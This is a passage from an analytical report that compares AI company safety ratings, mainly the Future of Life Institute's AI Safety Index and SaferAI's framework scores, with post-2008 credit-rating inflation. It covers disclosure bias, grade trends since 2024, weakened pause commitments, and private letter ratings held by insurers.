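Like Information Sharing, Governance and Existential Safety put no pair of companies in the opposite order. Safety Frameworks gets one more pair right than Information Sharing does, but it gets two wrong. By the same reasoning, someone could call the whole index a governance index. These figures can't show whether openness leads to good grades in other areas or whether well-run companies tend to be good at everything, including openness.

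The close match between Information Sharing grades and overall rankings is also recent. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Meta got the lowest Information Sharing grade of the eight companies, a D-, but ranked above DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud overall.

Disclosure affects the grades more widely through the other domains. If a company never mentions its tests for biological weapons risk, reviewers can't give it credit for them. On a rough count, reviewers could grade a company that published nothing on only about eight of the 37 indicators: the four benchmarks, safety incidents, military use, its record with whistleblowers, and its lobbying. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, those eight would make up about 17% of the overall score, and the other 83% would depend at least partly on what the company chose to disclose.

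Publishing alone doesn't earn a good grade. xAI has published a safety framework but got a D for Safety Frameworks, only one step above the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework. Reviewers found that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions and has no audit or oversight body. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

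The Current Harms domain is the closest to real outcomes and the best evidence against the view that the grades measure disclosure. Its grades differ most often from those in the other domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- there, while Meta got a D-, even though Meta publishes more about its safety practices. Reviewers cited child safety concerns at Meta, including a $375 million jury finding, and surprisingly good benchmark results at Alibaba. xAI failed largely because people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images, including of minors.

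The grades therefore partly measure disclosure and partly measure safety practices. Reviewers judge the content of the evidence they have, but they have more of it for companies that are more open, and they mostly treat a lack of evidence for a practice as a sign that the company doesn't follow it. So the grades should be more informative about differences between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all publish a lot, than about whether DeepSeek's practices are worse than Z.ai's.

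### Promises and practice

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. It can't verify what companies report, so it assumes that official statements are true. Its index also omits some important practices. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they spend on protecting their model weights, so the institute looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead.

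Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI face a harder version of the problem because they rate only what companies promise in their frameworks. They point out that a company with strong internal practices could score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They respond that the criteria cover things a company ought to document anyway. This is a good reason to give undocumented practices no credit when the purpose is accountability, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which company is safer.

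SaferAI's scores also reflect whether a promise exists, not whether it is a good one. A company can earn a high score for setting a threshold at which it must strengthen its safeguards, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it. It can also earn credit for promising outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and her co-authors say their method can't detect either fault.

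SaferAI's grade also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its promises, because SaferAI rates the text of the final framework. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber evaluations. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published after releasing Grok 4. It still scored 16%, close to the median of 18%.

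The index also includes evidence from outside the framework, which reveals some of these gaps. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba all had whistleblowing records that didn't match their policies. The institute had described the general pattern before, when Cumming (2025) announced the December edition under the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

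A company can also close the gap between promise and practice by weakening the promise. Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. A company that drops a promise it would have broken becomes more honest but no safer, and a rating based on documents may reflect only the loss of the promise.

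Stelling and colleagues say that raising the median framework to the peer ceiling could make companies substantially safer, if better frameworks go along with lower risk. An accuracy ratio would test whether they do. Until someone can calculate one, the case for the ratings rests on the experience of other industries, where similar practices have helped manage risk for decades.

### Objections from the companies

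Besides its complaint to Axios about open models, Mistral told the news agency AFP, whose story NDTV carried, that the index doesn't fit its approach to developing models. AFP noted that the three Chinese companies in the index also make open models and also finished in the bottom half. (It mixed up two of them, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.)

That pattern could mean the index is unfair to open developers, or that these developers do less about safety. The domain grades support the second explanation, at least for Mistral. The indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, where the objection is strongest, belongs to Current Harms. If the institute dropped that domain, Mistral's remaining grades would be the same as DeepSeek's and still the lowest of the nine.

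Zico Kolter, the chief scientist of Gray Swan, gives another reason to hold open developers to the same standard. He says that someone who hosts an open model wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. Mistral is right that its customers can add their own controls, but they may do it badly or not at all.

Mistral has a better case on how its models behave. The institute reports that they do poorly on its safety benchmarks, while Ulurmak and Kurban give Mistral Large 3 the second-highest resistance of their ten models. Both findings could be right, since they come from different tests. The high resistance score casts doubt on the idea that Mistral's models must be the least safe because the company came last, though it would not excuse the lack of a safety framework.

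The state regulates the Chinese companies more directly. Binding rules in China require security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or suspend a service. The institute says it isn't obvious whether American companies are more likely to keep their own promises than Chinese companies are to follow draft laws and standards.

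Chinese companies also publish fewer voluntary pledges, so silence may mean different things in different countries. Suppose half the companies in each country test their models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, and the rest have no such tests to report. In a country where 80% of the companies that test also publish their results, a silent company has about a 17% chance of having tested. In a country where only 30% publish, the chance is about 41%. A reviewer who gives an F for silence in both countries is harsher on companies in the second, even though the written standard is the same.

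But Chinese regulation doesn't cover everything the index does. According to the institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, such as help with making biological weapons. A company that only follows the law therefore has nothing to report for much of the Risk Assessment domain. Reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". National rules also can't explain the gap between Alibaba Cloud's score of 0.87 and DeepSeek's 0.47, since both companies work under the same rules.

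Companies that didn't answer the institute's survey could object too. In July, the five that answered all ranked above the four that didn't. As with the incidents, a split this clean would happen by chance only once in 126 times.

Part of the explanation must be that companies with better practices are more willing to answer questions about them. Mistral would probably still have come last if it had answered, unless it had a lot of unpublished work to describe.

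xAI offers a rough test, because it had answered in earlier editions and didn't in July. Between December and July, its grade fell by a full letter in two domains, from a D to an F in Governance and from a C to a D in Information Sharing. These are the domains where the survey should matter most, since nearly half of its questions are about whistleblowing. But Z.ai answered the survey and also fell from a D to an F in Governance, so xAI's silence can't be the whole reason for its own fall.

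Readers can't tell whether an F means that reviewers saw bad practices or saw almost nothing. In Governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. All three got an F, and so did xAI, although it had published a framework that reviewers could assess. A company that declined the institute's invitations has less reason to object than readers do if reviewers missed something it could have told them. Max Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

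## Have the grades risen or bunched together since 2024?

The grades in the AI Safety Index rose during 2025 and have slipped a little since, but they haven't bunched at the top. The best overall grade went from a C in December 2024 to a C+ in July 2025 and has stayed there. Anthropic earned the best grade each time. Its scores in the last three editions were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, all more than a point below an A-.

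### Every grade so far

The series starts with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which covered six companies. The first two editions list Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
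| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The six companies that appear in every edition make a fairer comparison than all the companies graded. The three that the institute has added since December 2024 all score low, which makes the overall average misleading. It was 1.27 for the nine companies in July 2026, almost the same as for the six in December 2024.

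| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Standard deviation of the six | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Pairs of the six with different letters | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Pairs of all companies with different letters | 93% | 90% | 75% | 86% |

(The standard deviations treat the six as the whole group, not as a sample of a larger one.)

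The mean grade of the six developers has risen since 2024, but the grades have also spread further apart, so they are not crowding at the top. OpenAI has gained the most, 0.96 points, while Z.ai and xAI both score lower than they did then.

The scores bunched together once, near the bottom of the scale, in December 2025. Five of the eight companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17, which earned them a D or a D-, and fewer pairs of companies had different letter grades than in any other edition. By July 2026 the same five companies had spread out, with scores from 0.47 to 1.32.

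Between July and December 2025, the gap between the top three companies and the rest widened by one measure and narrowed by another. Cumming announced the December results with a headline that the top performers had widened the gap, and the distance between third and fourth place did grow, from 0.53 points to 0.91. But the average lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the other four companies graded in both editions shrank from 1.35 to 1.25, because DeepSeek and Z.ai gained more than the leaders did. The average lead over the same four companies then grew to 1.49 in July 2026.

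The domain grades aren't bunched together either. No company has ever received an A or A+ in any domain. In July 2026, only six of the 54 grades were B- or better, and 18 were Fs.

### Where the rise came from

The next table converts the published domain letters to numbers and averages them for the same six companies. Letters are rounded down, so the figures are slightly low, but this is true of every edition.

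| Domain | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.48 | 1.17 | 1.93 | 1.48 |
| Current Harms | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Existential Safety | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.33 |
| Information Sharing | 1.17 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Safety Frameworks accounts for a little over half of the net rise since 2024, and Information Sharing for about a third. The other four domains together barely changed, going from 1.17 to 1.23. Risk Assessment fell and then rose back to its starting score.

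The rise in Information Sharing grades is suspicious. The first edition called this domain Transparency and Communication, and its best grade was a C, which went to xAI and Zhipu AI. Anthropic got a D+. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an A- in the renamed domain and Zhipu AI a D. Of the 15 pairs among the six companies, six kept the same order, six reversed it and three were tied in at least one edition, so the first ranking did not help predict the second. By contrast, no pair reversed between July and December 2025. Companies are unlikely to have changed their openness that much in the first half of 2025, so most of the reshuffle probably came from a different set of questions.

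Anthropic's rise from a D+ to an A- in this domain accounted for about 0.4 of the 0.51 points its overall score gained in that edition. Without the new version of the domain, Anthropic might well still have had a C overall.

Safety Frameworks is the only domain in which the average has risen in every edition. Its best grade has also risen each time, from a D+ to a C, a C+ and then a B-. If the best grade kept rising at that pace, it would reach an A around the start of 2028. A straight-line projection from four points is not very reliable, but a ceiling effect would most likely appear in this domain first.

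### Changes to the index itself

The indicators changed far more between the first and second editions than they have since. The first edition had 42 indicators and the second, in July 2025, had 33. (The two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives the second figure as 34, but the full report lists 33.) For December 2025, the Future of Life Institute replaced two tests of how well models resist attack with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, because nobody could repeat the tests on newer models. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, bringing the total to 35. With the two added in July 2026, there are now 37, of which 31 have been in place since July 2025.

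The evidence and the graders also changed. Three of seven companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in July 2025, and five of eight did in December. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the new respondents, so reviewers had more to read about them. In July, the institute said the Safety Frameworks domain imported SaferAI's assessment, but from December its own panel did all the scoring. Some of the rise in that domain may come from the change of grader.

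Eleven people have served on the panel since 2024, but only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served for all four editions. This turnover affects comparisons over time, because replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one raises every company's score. A strict reviewer has little effect on comparisons within the same edition, such as Anthropic with Meta, because that reviewer marks every company down.

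A rough calculation shows how much changes to the panel could have moved the mean grade. Suppose reviewers' general strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, each reviewer stays equally strict across editions, and all of them grade every domain. New reviewers would then typically have moved the mean by 0.13 points between the first and second editions, 0.10 between the second and third, and 0.12 between the third and fourth. The actual changes were +0.32, +0.17 and −0.11. New reviewers alone probably can't explain the rise in the first half of 2025, but they could easily explain the fall in 2026. These effects would be larger if fewer reviewers graded each domain.

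### Practice, instrument and standard

A company's grade can change because the company does something different, because the scorecard measures something different, or because the level of safety that counts as good enough has moved. Meta's grades are the best example of a company doing something different. Meta failed the Safety Frameworks domain in December 2024. It then published a framework and got a D+ in both 2025 editions, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute raised the grade to a C- for a more detailed framework. Each letter covers a range of scores, so this domain accounts for between a quarter and half of Meta's 0.67-point rise since 2024. The change is real, but we can only be certain that Meta's published framework changed.

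Changes in practice don't always show up in the grade. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial. By December it had left the trial out, yet its Risk Assessment grade rose from a C+ to a B. The company may have improved in other ways that reviewers thought more important.

Changes to a scorecard, such as to its questions or evidence, can also change a company's grade. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved its indicator on lobbying from Governance to Information Sharing. Anthropic had been relatively supportive of AI legislation, while the institute was urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws. Taking lobbying out of Governance should have lowered Anthropic's grade there and raised the other two companies' grades. Anthropic fell from an A- to a B-, OpenAI rose from a C- to a C+, and Google DeepMind rose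 from a D to a C-. Other evidence for Governance changed as well, so the move doesn't fully explain these shifts, but a reader who saw only the letters would have thought that Anthropic's governance had got much worse.

DeepSeek's score is harder to interpret. It rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in December 2025, then fell to 0.47 in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute had conceded in July 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric", and for the December edition it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The two Chinese companies graded in both that edition and the previous one gained 0.50 and 0.65 points, while the other five companies gained an average of 0.11.

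DeepSeek's score for Risk Assessment had been zero, meaning every reviewer who graded it gave an F. In December it got a D, although the institute named only xAI and Z.ai as having shared more about their risk assessments and was still telling DeepSeek to publish basic evaluations of its models. The grading method seems to have changed, rather than DeepSeek's disclosures. But reviewers had the same kind of summary in July 2026 as in December, and DeepSeek's grade went back to an F, so the summary can't fully explain the D. Perhaps the new panel gave it less weight, or expected more.

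A company that promises to stop development at a danger threshold sets its own standard and can later change it. According to Axios, reviewers said the top four companies were "moving the goalposts" by weakening these pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do, and that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. It also says one reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pledge.

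A scorecard that measured only whether companies kept their word could reward the weaker pledges. The index is mostly meant to measure whether the pledges are adequate, so it should mark the weaker ones down. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The Safety Frameworks grades hardly reflect this. Between December and July, Google DeepMind fell from a C+ to a C, OpenAI kept its C+, and Meta and Anthropic each rose one step. Anthropic's B- is the highest grade any company has received in this domain. Reviewers liked other parts of its framework, such as the outside reviews of risk reports, and these may have outweighed the weaker pledge. Anyone who thinks the pause commitment was the most important part of a framework has reason to doubt that B-.

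Reviewers' expectations can also rise, which would push grades down. The written grading scales are absolute, but whether a safeguard is adequate depends on what it has to guard against. The institute's July 2026 report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. A sensible reviewer might therefore give a company a B for its cybersecurity tests in 2024 and a C for the same tests in 2026. The institute has also given reviewers more legal reference points, first the EU's code and then laws in three US states, and these probably have at least some influence on grades.

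Anthropic's flat score since July 2025 could therefore mean that its practices haven't improved, or that they have improved about as fast as the panel's expectations have risen. The published grades don't show which. They are somewhat more useful for comparing companies with each other over time, because a rise in expectations should affect every company in an edition. Meta went from 0.10 points behind xAI in December 2024 to 0.67 ahead in July 2026, a reversal that higher standards wouldn't easily produce.

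### Breaks in the other series

SaferAI's ratings are no easier to follow over time. It published its first set in October 2024 and had changed both the scope and the scale by July 2025, so the 2025 percentages can't be compared with the earlier scores. The highest score in 2025 was Anthropic's 34%. The Future of Life Institute lists a further update in July 2026. SaferAI does have one advantage over the index, in that it rates documents. Old versions of a framework don't change, so somebody could score the 2024 versions on the current criteria to see how much companies have improved.

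Wan and colleagues report that scores on Stanford's transparency index rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. But they also changed the test in 2025, adding indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could lose points because it had never published what the new indicators cover.

The 2025 edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If each newcomer had the average score of its group (36 for Alibaba and DeepSeek, 15 for xAI), the 2025 average without them would have been about 44 instead of 41. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in that edition, much closer to the top of the scale than any grade in the AI Safety Index, but most companies scored far lower.

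## Did credit ratings cluster at the top after 2008?

Credit ratings mostly did not cluster at the top after 2008. They had clustered at AAA, the top grade, before 2008, in securities that banks built out of pooled loans. Less than 1% of corporate bonds were rated AAA at the time, and raters became harsher on companies after the crisis. Ratings have since been too generous again in parts of the markets for commercial mortgages and private credit. In private credit, the best estimates are that ratings are one to three steps too high, rather than clustered at AAA.

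The claim that ratings clustered conflates two different faults, crowding and inflation. Grades are crowded when many of those rated share the top of the scale, and inflated when they are higher than quality justifies. If every borrower in a group is extremely safe and rightly gets AAA, the grades are crowded but not inflated. A rater who raises every BB to a BBB inflates the grades without putting anyone at the top.

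### How a bond gets its grade

Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. The grades run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to C and below, with pluses and minuses in between. Each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or above count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk.

The upper half of this scale makes very fine distinctions. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) lists the default rates that Fitch assumed for each grade. The ten grades from AAA to BBB- cover annual rates from 0.02% to 0.75%, while the ten from BB+ to C cover 1.07% to 29.96%. At those rates, 1,000 AAA bonds would produce one default every five years on average. A rater could therefore grade quite a few bonds several notches too high, and it could take years for defaults to reveal the error.

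Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors in books. According to Financial History (2015), some investors got the ratings from others who had paid. Now the borrower, or issuer, usually pays. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using bond ratings to set how much capital broker-dealers must hold against losses, and it created a category of recognised agencies whose ratings counted. After that, a high rating could save the bond's holder money even if it provided no new information.

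A tranche is a slice of a pool of loans with a set place in the order in which losses are absorbed. Suppose two bonds each promise $1 and each have an independent 10% chance of paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, which has a 19% chance. The senior tranche fails only if both default, which has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1). With a third bond and a third tranche, the chances of failure are 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two of the three tranches are safer than the original bonds.

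But defaults are rarely independent. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation between defaults is r, both default with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 10% and r at 0.2, that is 2.8%, compared with 1% if defaults were independent. A rater who judged each bond's risk perfectly but assumed independence would therefore understate the senior tranche's risk almost threefold. With perfect correlation, the risk is 10%, the same as for a single bond, so pooling does not reduce it.

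### Sixty per cent AAA

About 60% of the world's structured products (securities made by pooling and tranching) had a AAA rating, according to Fitch figures cited by Coval and colleagues. By mid-2007 there were 37,000 such issues in the US alone. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from rating corporate bonds.

Tranching produces many AAA securities even without favours from the rater, so a 60% share doesn't prove inflation. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default within five years, which would earn a junk rating of BB+. They assumed that a defaulting bond still repays half its value and set the correlation at 0.2. The senior tranche, which loses money only after the pool has lost 12% of its value, made up 88% of the pool and got a AAA. That grade is correct if the assumptions are right.

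The grades were badly wrong. During 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by other asset-backed securities, including 14% of those initially rated AAA. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of this kind that year, and 27 of them were later downgraded to junk.

Coval and colleagues put much weight on honest error, which tranching multiplies. If each bond in the three-bond pool has a true risk of 15% instead of 10%, the senior tranche's risk rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. A 50% increase in the bonds' risk therefore more than triples the tranche's risk. Banks also pooled junior tranches and divided them into new tranches, which multiplied errors again. Senior tranches also fail mainly in deep recessions, when much else is failing too.

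There is evidence of leniency as well as error. Cohen and Manuszak (2013), in *Ratings Competition in the CMBS Market*, studied commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) from 2002 to 2007. They found that the cushion of junior claims under the top tranches was thinner when Fitch had a larger share of the market or was more likely to win a particular deal. *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* (2019) uses a model from auction research and also finds that raters in this market distorted ratings in issuers' favour. Griffin and Tang (2012) found evidence that a rater had used its discretion to adjust results for CDOs upwards. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, cite that paper among the research that links inflated ratings to competition between agencies.

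Ratings before 2008 were both crowded at the top and inflated, for partly different reasons. Tranching would have put many securities in the top grade even if the ratings had been accurate. Optimistic assumptions and commercial pressure added securities that didn't belong there.

### Companies got lower grades

Corporate ratings fell after the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform of financial regulation, exposed raters to new penalties. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, found that raters then gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings (low grades for borrowers that didn't default), and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) gives the figures for 2006 to 2012. Raters put bonds below investment grade 20% more often, false warnings nearly doubled, and stock and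 bond prices fell only about half as much after a downgrade as they had before.

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached a much kinder verdict. He found no decline in the performance of corporate ratings during or after the crisis, and most of his tests showed an improvement. In his view, the failures were specific to the parts of the agencies that rated financial instruments.

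These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because even an accurate downgrade moves prices only if investors believe it and didn't already know the firm had become riskier. deHaan (2017) also reports that sophisticated investors relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis, probably because the failures in structured products had damaged the agencies' reputation. An earlier draft, *The Financial Crisis and Credibility of Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2013), dates the fall in the information content of rating changes to mid-2007, three years before Dodd-Frank. If that is right, a comparison of price reactions before and after 2010 partly measures lost trust rather than the effect of the law.

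The law also removed an exemption that had let companies tell raters things they hadn't told the public, which may have made ratings less newsworthy. *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act and the Timing* (Oxford Business Law Blog, 2017) reports that downgrades then became more likely to follow earnings announcements, when investors had already seen the bad news. *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), on the same study, concludes that downgrades became less timely. The agencies had argued that the change would make little difference to how they work.

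The near doubling of false warnings suggests that raters made more real mistakes as well as becoming stricter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year. A rater that puts 100 borrowers below investment grade, including 15 of those 20, gives 85 false warnings and misses five defaults. If it becomes stricter and puts 120 below investment grade, it might catch 17 defaults, with 103 false warnings and three misses. The order of the borrowers may not have changed, in which case the accuracy ratio would stay the same. But false warnings would rise by only 21%, about as much as the number of low grades.

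Whichever study has the better measure of accuracy, neither shows corporate grades drifting upwards after 2008.

Government borrowers are a partial exception. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US states were higher and more stable after the act, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. The higher ratings alone don't show that S&P inflated them, because yields on the states' bonds were also lower. Investors may have agreed that the states had become safer, although the study attributes part of the fall in yields to the ratings themselves.

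### New raters for commercial mortgages

Flynn and Ghent's *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* studied agencies that began rating structured products when the established agencies had a terrible reputation and generous ratings brought in little extra fee income. The newcomers still gave higher ratings than the established agencies, especially to tranches that receive only interest. Some evidence also suggests that the established agencies became more generous where newcomers gained market share.

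S&P's behaviour fits that pattern. Baghai and Becker report in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that after a procedural mistake shut S&P out of a large part of the CMBS market, it eased its standards compared with other raters and won back some of the business. By 2014 it was grading 75% of the year's single-borrower deals, according to Financial Advisor. Banks had begun dropping Moody's in 2013 because it wanted more protection for investors.

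In 2014, for example, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs underwrote a $1 billion offering and asked Moody's, Fitch and a newer agency, Kroll, for their views. Moody's and Fitch were more conservative about some of the bonds, and the banks hired only Kroll to rate those. This is called rating shopping, and it was possible because the banks could see the likely grades before deciding whether to buy them. Kroll downgraded riskier parts of the deal in 2017, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017).

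However, *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* found that the distortion in issuers' favour became smaller after the crisis. This is compatible with Flynn and Ghent's results, because newcomers can be more generous than established agencies in the same years even if the whole market is stricter than it was in 2006. The evidence therefore suggests that ratings in this market were still inflated after 2008, but less than before the crisis.

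### Ratings that the public can't see

The most recent case involves private letter ratings. Callahan (2025), in *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*, quotes the SEC's definition: an agency sends the rating to the issuer or a limited number of others and doesn't publish it. US life insurers held $478 billion of bonds with such ratings in 2025, ten times as much as when the growth began in the late 2010s. Drexler and Polacek, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, put that at 8% of the assets in insurers' general accounts. A study from Columbia Business School has almost the same total, $481 billion, but Institutional Investor gives its share as 12%, because it counts only bonds. (Moody's figure of $807 billion, which Recamara (2026), in *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*, reports, covers a wider class of private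 and illiquid bonds.)

Small agencies have taken most of the business of rating private securities. According to IMF figures in Institutional Investor, the three big agencies rated about 1,000 of these securities in 2019 and the same number in 2023, when small, specialised agencies rated about 7,000.

Insurers have a reason to want high ratings, because regulators use a bond's rating to set the capital an insurer must hold against it. Until 2021 there were six capital categories, and a AAA bond needed as much capital as an A- bond. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, then replaced them with 20 to match capital more closely to risk. The capital required for a BB- bond rose from 4.46% of its value to 6.02%, while the requirement for a BB+ bond fell from 4.46% to 3.15%. An insurer that could get a BB- bond rated two notches higher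 would therefore nearly halve the capital it had to hold against that bond. Under the old system, moving up a notch within a category had not reduced the capital required.

Among large insurers, those that stood to lose most from the change moved further into privately rated bonds. Drexler and Polacek found the effect as early as 2018, a year after the NAIC announced its plans. It peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. The insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but that wouldn't explain why insurers facing higher capital charges used them more.

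Privately rated bonds have also done worse than their grades suggest. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for those with public ratings. Because the two groups had only 34 and 53 defaults, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about three and seven. After adjusting for differences in the kinds of bonds in each group, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings were about one notch too high overall, a result that is barely statistically significant. They were about three notches too high for the better-graded half of the bonds, BBB+ and above, with no sign of inflation below that.

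Private ratings also barely predicted default, whereas among publicly rated bonds, default rates rose as ratings fell. Private ratings therefore became worse at separating good bonds from bad without crowding at AAA, although 64 private defaults spread across so many grades are thin evidence for the shape of the whole scale.

Investors seem to have recognized the extra risk. They demanded 1.26 percentage points more in yield on a privately rated bond than on a publicly rated one with the same grade, partly because privately rated bonds are harder to sell. Among bonds with similar yields, Drexler and Polacek found almost no difference in default rates. The misleading grades mainly distorted capital requirements, which are based on them.

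Other estimates also suggest that private ratings are inflated. NAIC staff compared private ratings with their own assessments and found the private ones much higher, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). Harris and Healy (2025), in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, put the average gap at 2.7 notches, with 3 for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. That average is close to the Chicago result, but The Royal Gazette notes that the review covered only 109 securities and that the NAIC retracted it without issuing a new version. The Columbia study, which hasn't been peer reviewed, found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade.

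The rating agency KBRA, formerly Kroll, disputes the Columbia results in *Private Credit*. According to Private Equity Wire, KBRA sees only "pockets of regulatory sensitivity" and no general shortage of capital. KBRA sells these ratings and so has a stake in defending them, but it has a point about scale. The Columbia authors estimate that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold $4.5 billion more capital, which is under 1% of the value of the bonds.

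In *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025) worry more about a crisis. Harris and Healy report the paper's warning that small agencies under commercial pressure may inflate ratings, which could hide risks and contribute to fire sales. About a quarter of investments at insurers linked to private equity groups relied on private ratings in 2024.

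Regulators now require insurers to file the reasoning behind each private rating, and since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to challenge a rating it finds unreasonable, for instance because the bond's yield is out of line with its grade. These rules may be why the link between capital charges and private ratings had faded by 2025.

### Does it matter who pays?

People usually blame inflated ratings on issuers paying for them. The best test comes from 1974, when S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with those given to the same bonds by Moody's, which already charged issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and no different afterwards. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fee was higher or the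 borrower weaker.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same history. It finds that after the two agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies paid by investors. Perhaps companies told a rater more once they were paying it, and S&P's earlier grades had been too low. A rise in grades after the payer changes therefore isn't enough to show inflation, and only later defaults can show whether the higher grades were justified.

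Drexler and Polacek say that investors pay for private letter ratings, yet these grades were still too high. An investor deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating, but an insurer that has to hold capital against the bond benefits from an inflated one. How the payer will use the grade seems to matter at least as much as whether the payer is buying or selling the bond.

### Which part of the claim holds

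| Ratings | Years | What happened | Crowded at AAA? | Too high for the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured products | Up to 2007 | About 60% at AAA | Yes | Yes |
| Corporate bonds | 2007 | Under 1% at AAA | No | No sign of it |
| Corporate bonds | After 2010 | Lower ratings | No | No, and possibly too low |
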